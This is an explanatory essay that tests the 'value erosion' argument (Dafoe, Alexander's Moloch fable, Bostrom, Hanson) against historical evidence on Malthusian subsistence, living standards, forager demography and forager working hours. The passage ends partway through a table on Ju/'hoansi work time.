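# Culture and leisure in subsistence-era societies as evidence about value erosion

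## What is value erosion, and why look to poor societies for evidence?

Value erosion is the loss of things people value because those who give them up outcompete those who keep them. The name comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, began with the narrower worry that developers racing to build advanced AI have a reason to cut corners on safety. Strong enough competition likewise gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice anything else people value that trades off against competitive performance. His present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. In the long run, he wrote, competition could favour countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values.

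The same reasoning applies to much older and more ordinary things, such as art, play, ritual, storytelling and love. Most of these are *non-productive activity*, meaning activity that doesn't directly yield food, shelter, tools or defence. They may still help indirectly, as when a dance helps a band of hunters stick together. People who disagree about value erosion disagree largely about how big these indirect benefits are.

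If poverty and competition do strip these things away, the effect should be visible in the past. Until a few centuries ago, nearly everyone was poor and lived mainly by farming or by foraging (hunting, fishing and gathering), so their history is the closest available test.

### The argument, step by step

The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander (2014) told the argument as a fable in *Meditations on Moloch*. A few rats arrive on an island full of edible plants. They laze about, eat and compose great works of art. They also breed, a dozen young at a time, and within a couple of generations the island holds ten thousand rats, which is all it can feed. From then on some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art and spends the time scrounging for food, so slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat composes anything, and any sect that tries to bring art back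 dies out.

Without the rats, the argument has four steps:

1. A population grows until it fills its niche, and from then on births equal deaths.
2. Some members drop a non-productive activity and put the time and food into surviving and raising young.
3. They leave more descendants than their neighbours, and the descendants keep the new habit.
4. Their share of the population rises every generation until the activity disappears. Anyone who revives it starts at the same disadvantage, so it does not come back.

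Nobody in this story has to dislike art. Every rat on the island might prefer the old days, and it would make no difference.

The last two steps are a case of *selection*, in which genetic or cultural traits spread because their carriers leave more descendants or imitators. Imitation matters because a way of life can disappear without anyone dying. Dafoe described both routes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that once one group has an advantage, the others either adopt its ways or lose their resources to it.

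How fast would this go? Suppose artists leave a fraction $s$ fewer surviving descendants than non-artists, and children always take after their parents. If $r_0$ is the starting ratio of artists to non-artists, then after $t$ generations the ratio is

$$r_t = r_0(1-s)^t.$$

If the two groups start equal in number and artists have a 5% disadvantage, artists fall to one in a thousand after about 135 generations, or some 3,400 years at 25 years a generation. With a 1% disadvantage, it takes about 690 generations, or 17,000 years, which is longer than farming has existed. So even if every step of the argument is right, whether the loss would show up in recorded history depends on the size of $s$.

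The fable also depends on assumptions that a human society might not meet. The hours saved by giving up art have to produce more food, and the food has to result in more surviving children. Those children have to inherit the habit of doing without art. Neighbours must not punish or shun people who give it up, and no one must be able to organise a truce. Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* disputes the fable's psychology, arguing that niceness can win if one assumes people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. Alexander himself granted that real evolution is less Malthusian than the ideal case.

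### Malthusian equilibrium and subsistence income

Step 1 comes from the English political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834). Malthus held that when workers earn more, more of their children survive, and the extra workers drive wages back down. This process settles into a *Malthusian equilibrium*, in which births equal deaths and gains in output lead to more people rather than higher income. The economic historian Brad DeLong thinks this describes most of the farming past. In *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course, DeLong (2026) wrote that between 5000 BC and AD 1500 better technology led to more people, not better lives.

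*Subsistence income* is the income per person at which births equal deaths. It can be much higher than *bare subsistence*, the least food, fuel, clothing and shelter that keeps a person alive and able to work. For example, if two valleys have the same soil but one is malarial, more people die in the malarial valley at any given income, so births and deaths balance there only at a higher income. Its inhabitants are in Malthusian equilibrium but still have something to spare for feasts or musical instruments.

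That slack does not refute the argument, though. A family in the malarial valley that skipped the feast and used the savings to raise another child would still grow faster than neighbouring families. Slack explains how people near subsistence can spare resources for culture, but not why the culture survives selection.

### All work and no fun

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about future people ten years before Alexander made it about rats. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) lists things that arguably give human life much of its meaning, including humour, love, game-playing, art, dancing, friendship and parenting. People enjoy these things because the dispositions behind them were adaptive in the past, but those dispositions may not stay adaptive. In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the way to maximise fitness is "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", dull,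 repetitive labour aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some measure of output. Bostrom thought this world would be radically impoverished even if the workers were conscious.

The scenario involves *emulations*, or ems, which Bostrom called uploads. An emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would and can be copied. Copying would bring back Malthusian conditions. Bostrom pointed out that rich countries avoid these conditions today because people want fewer children than they could support and because children take about 15 years to mature. A copy of an adult is already mature, so a population of emulations might double in days. No economy grows that fast, and income per emulation would fall until frequent copying became unaffordable.

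The economist Robin Hanson worked out such a society in *The Age of Em* (2016). Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex, *Book Review*, illustrates the wage collapse with a company that has a thousand openings for programmers, finds one brilliant, hard-working person and copies her a thousand times. Labour becomes so plentiful that wages drop to the cost of renting the hardware an em runs on. Alexander feared that employers would then edit out whatever did not serve the job, starting with sexual desire and wandering attention. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underrated how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind finds hidden problems, and people who look after their relationships often do better than people who only do the next task. These behaviours exist, he argued, because they helped our ancestors compete.

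Bostrom distinguished two ways in which people who keep their pastimes, whom he called "eudaemonic agents", could lose. They might run out of resources and go extinct, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards nothing. He counted both as disasters, the second because fitness-maximisers would take resources that could have gone to better uses. The two outcomes look very different to a historian. A band of foragers that still sings and dances on a continent otherwise filled by farmers has kept its culture, but it has lost in the second sense.

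He also did not claim that any of this will happen. He wanted to undermine the confidence that evolution, left alone, leads to good outcomes.

### The objection from history

The obvious reply is that humanity has already lived on the rats' island, for a very long time, and the art is still here.

Bostrom accepted the facts behind this reply. He noted that "even our Pleistocene ancestors" did many of the useless-looking things people do today, such as dancing, joking, writing poetry and throwing parties, so modern wealth and small families don't fully explain them. (The Pleistocene is the ice-age epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago.) He suggested that these activities were *costly signals*, displays that people believe because they are too hard to fake. A sick person, for example, cannot copy a good dancer's show of health and stamina. On this view, dancing survived because it benefited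 the dancer, and Bostrom doubted that such displays would still bring benefits in a world of uploads.

Hanson draws a more cheerful lesson from much the same past. In *The Age of Em* he says that foragers and farmers both lived near subsistence, but he rejects the common picture of their lives as horrific hells. He describes foragers as playful people with music, dance, art, stories and gossip. He also calls the rich industrial present a "dreamtime", an unusual period in which wealth shields people from the consequences of maladaptive behaviour.

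Alexander's position is the easiest to test against the historical record. He too had to explain why people still make art, and one of his answers was that humanity is living through a windfall of spare resources, and while it lasts people have room for "silly non-optimal things" like music, philosophy and love. If the windfall is what protects these things, people who never had one should have had little of them.

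Some of the historical evidence is less reassuring. By Hanson's own account, farmers had less leisure than foragers and spent less time on music and art, yet farming spread anyway. *Will humanity choose its future?* (Assadi, 2025) treats the rise of agriculture as a change that nobody chose and that competitive pressure caused. Poor people may still have kept a great deal of culture while the most leisured ways of life became less common.

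*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022), a handbook chapter with the same title as his earlier essay, answers a different historical objection, that long-run trends have favoured humanity despite military and economic competition. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come about because machines made human labour more valuable, an effect AI could reverse. That seems a fair reply to someone who trusts in progress, but it doesn't explain why people who had made no progress went on carving, feasting and singing.

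### Poverty and competition

Discussions of value erosion often mention poverty and competition together, but the two should be distinguished. Poverty means having few resources per person, while competition means having rivals who gain by sacrificing more than you do.

A society can be poor without much competition of this kind. For example, in an isolated village on bad soil where custom fixes each household's share of the land, a household that skipped the harvest festival would save some grain but get no more land, and it might lose its neighbours' help at the next planting. Competition also occurs where no one is short of food. Dafoe's example is that Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for Congress included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

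Poverty also differs from competition in that it limits what people can spend without necessarily causing permanent loss. A hungry family may cancel a wedding feast this year and hold a bigger one after the next good harvest. Competition affects who is around later, and its effects accumulate. Bostrom suggested that it might even have effects before any rival arrives, because powers that foresee defeat might cut back on what they enjoy.

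Poverty and competition occur together in a Malthusian equilibrium, which is presumably why people conflate them. Population growth keeps everyone poor, and when the land can feed no more people, one family's extra surviving child takes the place of someone else's. But the evidence for each is different. Lavish funerals in a very poor village are good evidence that poverty alone does not abolish funerals. They are much weaker evidence about competition, unless people nearby buried their dead cheaply and stood to gain by it.

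### Three hypotheses

There are three broad views of what should happen to culture near subsistence. The first is that it is *stripped away*, as on the island. The second is that culture is a real disadvantage but *selection is too weak* to remove it, because the disadvantage is tiny, children do not reliably copy their parents, or conditions change before the loss adds up. The third is that culture *is useful enough to persist*, because it brings mates, allies, trust, skill or rest that at least make up for its disadvantages. Hanson argued this about breaks and friendships, and Bostrom's costly signals would imply it for the past.

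| Hypothesis | Long-settled poor societies | People who drop the activity | Stronger competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped away | Little non-productive activity | Leave clearly more descendants or imitators | Removes what remains |
| Selection too weak | Plenty, in amounts that follow no pattern of benefit | Leave slightly more, or the same | Starts to remove it |
| Culture pays | Plenty, most where the benefits are greatest | Leave fewer | Leaves it alone, or increases it |

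Finding art and festivals among the very poor counts against the first hypothesis but doesn't help decide between the other two. That distinction matters most to anyone worried about the future. If weak selection protected culture, faster reproduction and more exact copying would remove that protection. If culture survived because its benefits outweighed the resources it used, its future would depend on whether they still did.

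The third column lists the observation that would separate them, which is how many surviving children and imitators people have when they live under the same conditions but put different amounts into an activity. A household wealthy enough to hold a big feast can usually also feed its children, so a raw comparison will make feasting look beneficial even if it is pure waste. A fair comparison needs households of equal wealth, or an outside event, such as a ban, that stopped the activity in one place but not in a neighbouring one. It also has to count groups as well as households, because a ritual might harm every family that takes part and still help the whole band against its neighbours. Shirkers would then do better than others in their band, even though bands full of shirkers would disappear.

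The record is also biased in favour of the optimists. Songs and games that competition removed early left little or nothing to dig up, so the customs scholars can study are disproportionately the ones that lasted.

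## Did foragers and farmers really live at subsistence?

Songs and feasts in a poor society are evidence about value erosion only if a bit more food or fuel there meant a few more surviving children. People could own little without this being true. In that case, a family that gave up feasting would have left no more descendants than its neighbours, so selection would not have favoured giving it up.

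### A Malthusian model with numbers

In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter in the draft of *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), the economic historian Gregory Clark builds the standard model from three assumptions. Birth rates rise with income, death rates fall with income, and income per person falls as the population grows, because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. A farmer alone on fifty acres will keep cattle and mostly leave them to fend for themselves. With more workers, the same land can support dairy cows, then grain, then vegetable gardens, and each step produces more food per acre but less per worker.

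Here is an example with invented numbers. Set bare subsistence at an income of 1, and let $x$ be income above that. Suppose that, per 1,000 people per year,

$$\text{births} = 30 + 10x, \qquad \text{deaths} = 40 - 10x.$$

Births and deaths are equal when $x = 0.5$, so subsistence income is 1.5, which is 50% above bare subsistence. At an income of 1.8, there are 38 births and 32 deaths per 1,000 people, so the population grows by 0.6% a year and crowding pushes income back down. Below 1.5, the population shrinks and income rises again.

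Farming technique determines how many people live on the land, but not how well they live in the long run. Suppose income in a valley of $N$ people is $15/\sqrt{N}$, and the population is stable when income is 1.5. The valley then holds 100 people. A better plough that raises output by a fifth lifts income to 1.8 for a while, but the population grows to 144 and income returns to 1.5.

Custom and disease do change living standards. If couples marry later, so that there are 4 fewer births per 1,000 at every income, subsistence income rises to 1.7. A new disease that adds 4 deaths per 1,000 has exactly the same effect on income, though not on how long people live:

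| | Subsistence income | Births and deaths per 1,000 | Life expectancy at birth (years) | People in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 35 | 28.6 | 100 |
| Later marriage | 1.7 | 33 | 30.3 | 78 |
| More disease | 1.7 | 37 | 27.0 | 78 |

Clark concludes that before 1800 war, disorder and bad sanitation left survivors richer than peace and hygiene would have. He thinks that filthy, crowded cities helped keep English and Dutch incomes high in the eighteenth century, and that cleanliness let the Japanese survive on much less. European sailors found Tahitians tall and well fed, although Polynesia's mild climate and lack of malaria would lead one to expect a large, poor population. Clark attributes this to infanticide, internal warfare and human sacrifice.

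For value erosion, the level of subsistence income matters less than how strongly births and deaths respond to income. In the example, households that spend 10% of their income on festivals have one fewer birth and one more death per 1,000 people each year than households that skip them. Their numbers therefore grow 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly, or about 5% per 25-year generation. At that rate festivals, like the art in the earlier calculation, would nearly disappear in about 3,400 years. If births and deaths were a tenth as responsive to income, this would take ten times as long.

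### Wages, food and height

Clark claims that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. Foragers earned no wages, so Clark compared diets. Surveys of poorer English families from 1787–96, mainly those of farm labourers, give about 1,500 kilocalories per person per day. The median is 2,340 across twelve forager and small-scale farming groups that anthropologists studied in the twentieth century, with a range from 1,452 among the Yanomamo of Brazil to 3,827 among the Ache of Paraguay. The foragers' food was also more varied, and the English worked longer hours for theirs.

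This comparison probably understates how much the English ate. Farm labourers were only about 40% of the population, so Clark is comparing the poorer part of one society with the whole of the others. 1,500 kilocalories also seems too little to do farm work on. Allen (2013) calculated in *Poverty Lines in History, Theory, and Current International Practice* that the English population needed about 2,100 per person if the men did building labour and the women spun. He also warned that the English budgets of the 1790s were often incomplete, so some of the gap may be unrecorded food.

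Allen calculated what a man's wages could buy. He priced two baskets of goods, each with 1,940 kilocalories a day for an adult man. The "respectability" basket represents what a labourer in the south of England hoped for, including bread, meat, butter and beer. The "subsistence" basket, which Allen elsewhere calls "bare bones", gets most of its calories from the cheapest local grain, with some beans, a little fat and hardly any meat. Allen then divided a year's earnings, usually for 250 days of work, by the yearly cost of each basket for a family that consumed as much as three men. A ratio of 1 means the earnings just cover the family's basket.

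In the eighteenth century, labourers in London earned slightly more than the cost of the respectable basket and about four times the cost of the bare-bones one. Labourers in Florence and Vienna earned less than half the cost of the respectable basket, although in the fifteenth century they had lived as well as Londoners. Wages in Delhi and Beijing were similarly low. Workers in Asia and in central and eastern Europe earned about enough to buy the bare-bones basket. Allen, Bassino and colleagues, in *Wages, prices, and living standards in China, 1738–1925*, likewise found that building workers in Asia earned about as much as those in the poorer parts of Europe and far less than those in the north-west. When Allen raised the basket's food allowance to 2,100 kilocalories for every member of the family, workers in Asia and in central and southern Europe around 1800 earned too little to buy it.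 Either these men had no families to support, or their wives and children had to earn too.

That is about as close to bare subsistence as a working population can get, though even bare subsistence includes more than food. In *Absolute Poverty* (2016), Allen puts non-food necessities at about a quarter of the cost of survival.

England was richer, but its daily wages overstate what labourers had to live on. Clark reports that a farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. Two pounds a day will keep a man fit for work. The population was stable at both dates, so both wages were by definition at subsistence, and Clark concludes that subsistence rarely meant starvation. But the wage also had to cover days off and feed a family. If a labourer worked 250 days a year and his family ate as much as three men, as Allen assumes, the 1650 wage bought about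 two pounds a day for each adult man's share. That left nothing for rent or clothes unless somebody else in the family earned. The 1400 wage bought about four pounds. So "subsistence" in the same country could mean barely enough bread or twice that much.

Elsewhere the range was even wider, with no upward trend over time. By Clark's figures, a day's unskilled work bought 30 pounds of wheat in Athens in 408 BC, about 15 in Babylonia more than a thousand years earlier, and the equivalent of 4.5 in Kyoto in the 1790s.

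English labourers in the 1790s spent three-quarters of their money on food, and Clark infers that societies like this had little surplus for "culture", by which he means buildings, clothing, objects, entertainments and spectacles. His own budget figures make that hard to accept. About two-fifths of the food money went on meat, dairy products, beer, sugar and tea, which were expensive sources of calories compared with the oatmeal a family would have bought if its aim were to raise as many children as possible.

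Some historians think that England grew steadily richer. In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) added up the output of farms, industry and services for each year and divided it by population. They found that English income per head grew by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700, more than doubling over the period. They also found that it was already well above bare-bones subsistence in the late Middle Ages, when a large share of the population could afford meat, dairy produce and ale. Their 2015 book of the same title also finds a doubling and presents it as a correction to the idea of Malthusian stagnation.

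Clark's flat wages and this doubling can both be roughly right. Income per head includes rents and profits, which on Clark's estimate made up half or more of income in farming societies, and it also rises if people work more days a year. Some of the growth fits Malthus's model well, since one of the two fastest spells came during the Black Death, when there were suddenly fewer people on the same land. But on that model, income should then have fallen all the way back as the population recovered, and on these estimates it didn't. A defender of the model could answer that later marriage or dirtier towns had raised subsistence income in the meantime. That may be true, but if defenders can always appeal to a shift in the birth or death schedule, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the model.

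Adult height is a measure of living standards that doesn't depend on prices, since badly fed or sickly children grow into shorter adults. Clark gives a median of 165 cm for men in seventeen forager and other small-scale societies, against averages of about 167 cm for Europe and 162 cm for Asia in the nineteenth century. Nearly 9,500 European skeletons from between AD 1 and 1800 show no trend in height. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Karnofsky looked at a smaller set of forager societies and found that six of seven male averages were under 5'3" (160 cm). The difference is largely due to the samples, as Clark's includes the tall Plains Indians and several Arctic and Australian groups. Karnofsky also found that about 20% of forager children died before their first birthday and 35% before age 15. These figures leave little doubt that foragers were poor by modern standards, but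 they are less useful for judging how close anyone was to bare subsistence, because frequent childhood infections stunt growth even when there is plenty to eat.

### The forager population paradox

If foragers were in Malthusian equilibrium, their numbers should have been roughly constant, and over the long run they nearly were. Yet most of the forager populations that anthropologists have counted are growing, and a hundred people growing at 1% a year would outnumber today's world population in under two thousand years. Demographers call this the forager population paradox.

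*Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history* (Gurven and Davison, 2019) uses birth and death rates from ten small-scale societies to examine what it would take to bring population growth down to zero. The hunter-gatherers in the sample were growing by 1.1% a year on average. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa (also called the !Kung) grew by only 0.2%, the Ache by 2.6%, and the Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm as well as forage, by 3.8%.

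Changes in ordinary birth or death rates alone would not plausibly stop population growth. Women would need to have 3.8 children on average instead of 6.0, which is rare without widespread sterility, or life expectancy would have to fall from about 35 years to 21, below that of any human population on record. Random variation between good and bad years would have to be far larger than it is. Catastrophes alone could stop growth in the slowest-growing groups. For the Ju/'hoansi, one year per century with five times the usual child deaths and twenty times the usual adult deaths would be enough. The fastest-growing groups would need such a year every few years, which is too often to count as a catastrophe.

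Gurven and Davison consider the most realistic combination to be five births per woman, 20% higher mortality in normal times and a disaster of that worst kind about every 120 years. Population would then repeatedly climb for a long time and drop suddenly.

In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (2020), Tallavaara and Jørgensen think much of the paradox comes from measurement. Archaeologists estimate ancient populations by counting radiocarbon dates, and the resulting growth rates are tiny, around 0.04% a year for Australia. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, and generated the radiocarbon record it would leave. The booms and crashes didn't appear in that record. It showed only the long-run average, which followed how much food the environment produced.

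They also found a rare written record of foragers over several generations, in tax lists of Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland from the 1550s onward. The number of taxpayers grew by 1–3% a year in good periods and then collapsed. War between Sweden and Russia caused one collapse, between 1577 and 1590. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and the Sámi complained at the time of hunger and scarce game.

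Those two crashes have different implications for culture. Giving up drum-making to hunt more might save a family from a shortage of game, but it would do little against a Russian raiding party. If war and epidemics caused most deaths, forager populations could have been in long-run balance without much pressure to spend less time on songs. The limit could also have been a resource other than food. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* starts from the principle that whichever resource is scarcest limits the population. If that resource was drinking water at the end of the dry season, for example, an extra hour of gathering food would not have supported any more people.

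### The invisible cliff

Farmers who settle new land are free of these pressures for a long time. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) simulates twenty people arriving in an empty valley with 1,000 hectares of good land. Every year the model calculates how much food the available workers can grow, compares it with what everyone needs, and adjusts births and deaths if there isn't enough.

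At first the settlers can grow three times the food they need. The population grows about 1.8% a year, and for 346 years nobody goes hungry. Food falls short in year 347, and about forty years later growth has almost stopped. By then the valley holds about 13,500 people, who eat two-thirds of a full diet, and life expectancy has dropped from 45 years to 30. Someone born near the end of the good period would have had little warning, because birth and death rates had not changed for more than three centuries.

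More land delays the drop in food per person but doesn't make it milder, and healthier conditions make it worse. When well-fed people have a life expectancy of 60, plenty lasts 237 years and people end up on 56% of a full diet, compared with 1,204 years and 85% when life expectancy is 30. Clark makes the same point about disease, but this model includes much more biological detail.

In the years of plenty, births and survival don't depend on food, so a household that skipped the harvest feast would have had more stored grain but no more children than other households. Selection against feasting could begin only in year 347. Art from a colony's first three centuries is therefore very poor evidence that art can survive Malthusian conditions, even if archaeologists find that the colony later starved.

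Plagues can bring back a period without hunger, but only if they are severe. Twenty people growing at the model's rate become roughly 8,800 after 346 years, so hunger starts at about that population. Gurven and Davison cite an average death toll of 30% in epidemics that followed outside contact in Amazonia. An epidemic that severe would cut the valley's 13,500 people to about 9,500, who would still be slightly short of food.

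These results come from a simulation of a closed valley with fixed technology and no emigration. Puleston and colleagues chose parameter values typical of prehistoric farmers, but they trust the direction of the effects more than particular numbers such as 346.

### Historians against Malthus

In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on the blog ACOUP, the ancient historian Bret Devereaux accepts Malthus's logic but rejects his premises. He argues that farming hasn't existed long enough to reach the Malthusian long run. Pre-industrial populations grew slowely even when well fed, so an invasion, a plague or a new technique usually arrived before the land was full. World population never stopped growing for long after farming began. The extra room created by a good invention or a well-run state could last for centuries, the timescale on which people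 live and states rise and fall.

Brad DeLong's figures, by contrast, suggest that most people did live near subsistence. In *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, he estimates that world population rose from about 15 million in 3000 BC to 480 million in AD 1500, doubling about every 900 years. Well-fed pre-industrial populations can triple in fifty years, as European settlers in the Americas did. DeLong thinks other populations grew more slowly mostly because malnutrition weakened children's immune systems and made women less fertile. He puts the typical standard of living at about $2.50 a day.

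DeLong also suggests why spare resources went into children. With population growing so slowly, about one woman in three had no son who survived into her middle age, and in a strongly patriarchal society a widow without a son might have no one to speak up for her. Families with a little extra therefore tried for another boy. If that is right, families had a strong reason to use any surplus for children rather than for feasts and ornaments.

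DeLong has the better evidence on how fast populations can grow. Settlers and modern foragers show that well-fed people can multiply quickly without modern medicine. But slow average growth shows only that deaths nearly matched births, not that hunger was responsible. Devereaux is right that the great plagues depended at least as much on trade routes and new germs as on hunger.

The disagreement is about how strongly births and deaths respond to income. In the valley with the new plough, half of the gain in income disappears in about forty years. If births and deaths were a tenth as responsive, that would take about four hundred years, leaving plenty of time for Devereaux's invasions and inventions to interrupt the decline. *A model of long-term population growth* describes an archaeological record of expansions lasting thousands of years, broken by recessions and oscillations over centuries.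 This pattern seems to fit neither a steady equilibrium nor an absence of limits.

In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris disputes the idea that nothing improved. He agrees that diets and health were typically no better in Columbus's day than in 4000 BC. But he compared excavated houses from around AD 1500 with houses thousands of years older and estimates that people's other possessions had roughly tripled. He points out that Malthus himself distinguished food, which is hard to increase, from "wrought commodities", which people can make in whatever quantity they want. Two societies with the same amount of grain per person can therefore have very different living standards. Devereaux makes a similar point about Roman pottery, tiled roofs and aqueducts.

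Clark could reply that food, clothing and shelter made up most of what people consumed, so if diets stayed the same, living standards largely did too. DeLong grants that ordinary people in 1500 had access to far more culture than people in 3000 BC, provided they could make use of it. Neither point weakens Morris's finding much. If Morris is right, the test of value erosion becomes more interesting, because people who were no better fed than their ancestors kept accumulating things they didn't need to survive. We would expect this if pots and ornaments compete only weakly with children for resources.

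### Which societies give a fair test?

The strongest test comes from long-settled farming regions where labourers earned about one bare-bones basket, such as northern China, northern India, Japan and much of central and southern Europe around 1800. These regions had little spare land, and labourers had little spending left to cut. England was richer, but it provides direct evidence linking wealth to descendants. Clark reports that between 1250 and 1800 the richest Englishmen left twice as many surviving children as the poorest, whose families were dying out. Rich and poor men differed in more than money, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra income. Still, it makes it likely that a labourer who spent extra income on ale and weddings had fewer grandchildren as a result.

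Labourers in fifteenth-century England and eighteenth-century London, and the Tahitians whom Captain Cook met, are a weaker test of the argument. Their populations may have been close to balance, but they had a good deal to spare, and anyone would expect such people to use some of it to enjoy themselves. Pioneers on new land barely test the argument.

Many of the foragers whom anthropologists have watched most closely were not living at subsistence either. The Ache population was growing by 2.6% a year and the Hadza population of Tanzania by 1.4%, so their leisure and songs come from a time of rapid population growth. The Ju/'hoansi and the Hiwi of Venezuela had much more stable populations and deserve more weight, although Gurven and Davison see no reason to think that they resemble ancient foragers better than the others do.

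Radiocarbon dates are too coarse to show whether a particular prehistoric carving comes from a decade of plenty or one of hunger. But foragers made ornaments and music for tens of thousands of years, and must have gone through a great many crashes. If these practices had carried even a 1% disadvantage per generation, the effect would have had long enough to show.

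## How much free time did foragers and farmers have?

Free time limits how much carving, dancing and storytelling people can do. If the value erosion argument is right, free time itself should also have disappeared near subsistence, because people who kept working should have outbred people who stopped to play, until nobody had more free time than the rest their bodies needed.

Until the 1960s, most anthropologists thought that foragers searched for food more or less from dawn to dusk and had no energy left for anything else. Researchers then began to measure how many hours foragers spent working.

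### The original affluent society

In July 1964 the anthropologist Richard Lee spent four weeks recording the work of a Ju/'hoansi camp of 23 to 40 people at Dobe, in the Kalahari Desert. He noted when each person left and came back, and weighed the meat and vegetables they brought home. As Kaplan recounts in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), adults spent 2.4 days a week, or about 20 hours, getting food. By Lee's figures, plants, which were easy to find, provided 71% of the camp's calories. An early news report, Time's *The Original Affluent Society*, gives Lee's estimate that the diet provided 2,140 kilocalories a day, when people of that size and activity needed 1,975.

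The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins built a general theory on these numbers. At a conference in 1966 he called foragers "the original affluent society", arguing that people can be affluent either by producing a lot or by wanting little. In his later essay *The Original Affluent Society*, he mocked textbooks for competing "to convey a sense of impending doom" about the Stone Age. He estimated that foragers spent three to five hours per adult per day getting food. He wrote that the Hadza spent less than two hours a day on it and had turned down farming to keep their leisure.

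If Sahlins was right, people for most of human history could have worked twice as long as they did but chose not to, generation after generation. That would be hard to reconcile with the fable of the rats.

### What counts as work?

Lee's 20 hours covered only the time people spent away from camp getting food. They still had to butcher the meat, cook, fetch water and firewood, clean up and mend their tools. When Lee added these tasks, the working week came to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women. Kaplan also reports that the Alyawarra, who live in a similar Australian desert and use similar tools, seemed to spend two to five times as long on food as the Ju/'hoansi because the researchers in Australia had also counted the time people spent processing it.

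Even with the longer week, foragers weren't overworked by modern standards. Lee pointed out that people in industrial societies do about 40 hours a week of housework, shopping and other chores on top of their paid jobs.

Some anthropologists would go further and count social life as work. Polly Wiessner, who also studied the Ju/'hoansi, thought that including the time they spent keeping up relationships could turn a 14-hour week into a 40-hour one. That is reasonable for measuring how busy people were, but not for testing value erosion, because visiting relatives is one of the things we would expect competition to eliminate. For this test, cooking and toolmaking should count as work, and visits should count as free time no matter how useful they are.

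Sahlins's other main source was weaker than Lee's. In 1948 two researchers timed foraging in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, for at most eleven days per group. The best-documented group, at Fish Creek, spent under four hours a day on food. But it consisted of nine adults, with no children to feed, whom the researchers had picked up at a mission station and persuaded to live off the land. By the fifth day several of the men were so tired of the food that they walked to the nearest settlement to buy flour and rice, and the researchers had to talk them into carrying on. Sahlins had serious reservations about this survey but still concluded from it that "the people do not work hard".

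### Why foragers stopped working

Even a 40-hour week leaves plenty of free time. Its relevance to value erosion depends on whether people could have turned it into food and, eventually, children. Sahlins thought that they could have, but that they didn't want more than they had.

The Ju/'hoansi wanted more than they had. The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with them, saw a great deal of leisure in camp even in the worst season, but she also found people who were very thin and complained of hunger all year round. A later re-analysis of the 1960s data, *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"*, calls their nutrition and health "at best, precarious". Lee's four-week study ended on 1 August, just before the three months when water and food were scarcest.

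Kaplan collects several better explanations for why hungry people would sit around. Often there was nothing worth hunting or gathering. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of one area's crop of mongongo nuts, a staple food, and heavy rain scattered the game. By August people had stopped working, which they said wasn't worth the effort, and they chatted and repaired their tools instead. The G/wi, who live further into the Kalahari, rested in the shade from about ten in the morning until four in the afternoon because the sand could reach 72°C and anyone who went out for long risked heatstroke. Working harder could also lead to overhunting, which might have left foragers with less to hunt the next year.

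Sharing also discouraged extra work. The Ju/'hoansi constantly pestered one another for food and goods, and accused those who refused of stinginess. Wiessner observed that people protected themselves from these demands by taking care not to become a "have". Men who had killed several large animals took a break and let others feed them, and women rarely gathered more than a few days' food for their families.

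On these explanations, less of foragers' leisure came at the expense of food. An extra hour of work in the midday heat might have brought in nothing, and an extra antelope would mostly have fed other people's children. A household that worked harder would not have pulled far ahead of its neighbours, so there was little selection against resting. Foragers did have free time, but it survived partly because working more would have brought their households so little extra food. It doesn't show that people kept their leisure under strong competition.

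### Larger samples

Later researchers sampled more people over longer periods. In *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019) combined records from eight small-scale societies that anthropologists had studied between 1972 and 1987. The anthropologists had picked people at random, looked for them at random times of day and written down what they were doing. Enough of these spot checks show how people divide their time, without anyone having to time activities or recall them later. The combined records contain 45,019 observations of 863 adults.

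Bhui and colleagues counted food production, cooking, toolmaking, housework, childcare, trade and learning as work. By this broad definition, men who did no commercial work worked 45 to 47 hours a week and women about 53. If they slept eight hours a night, they had about 60 of their 112 waking hours a week left for eating, washing, resting, visiting, ritual and play. Working hours varied a lot between societies, with a standard deviation of about eight hours for men. The Efe of central Africa, the only group in the sample that lived mainly by foraging, worked the second least.

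Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues, in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (2021), measured both time and energy. They combined nearly 64,000 observations of Hadza adults in 16 camps with records from researchers who had followed people on foraging trips. They counted everything involved in feeding oneself, including toolmaking, fetching firewood and even eating, and found that Hadza men worked about 50 hours a week and women about 40. Sahlins had described the Hadza as spending less than two hours a day getting food.

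| People | What counts as work | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ju/'hoansi, one camp, 1964 | Hunting and gathering | About 20 |
| The same camp | The above, toolmaking and housework | Men 44.5, women 40.1 |
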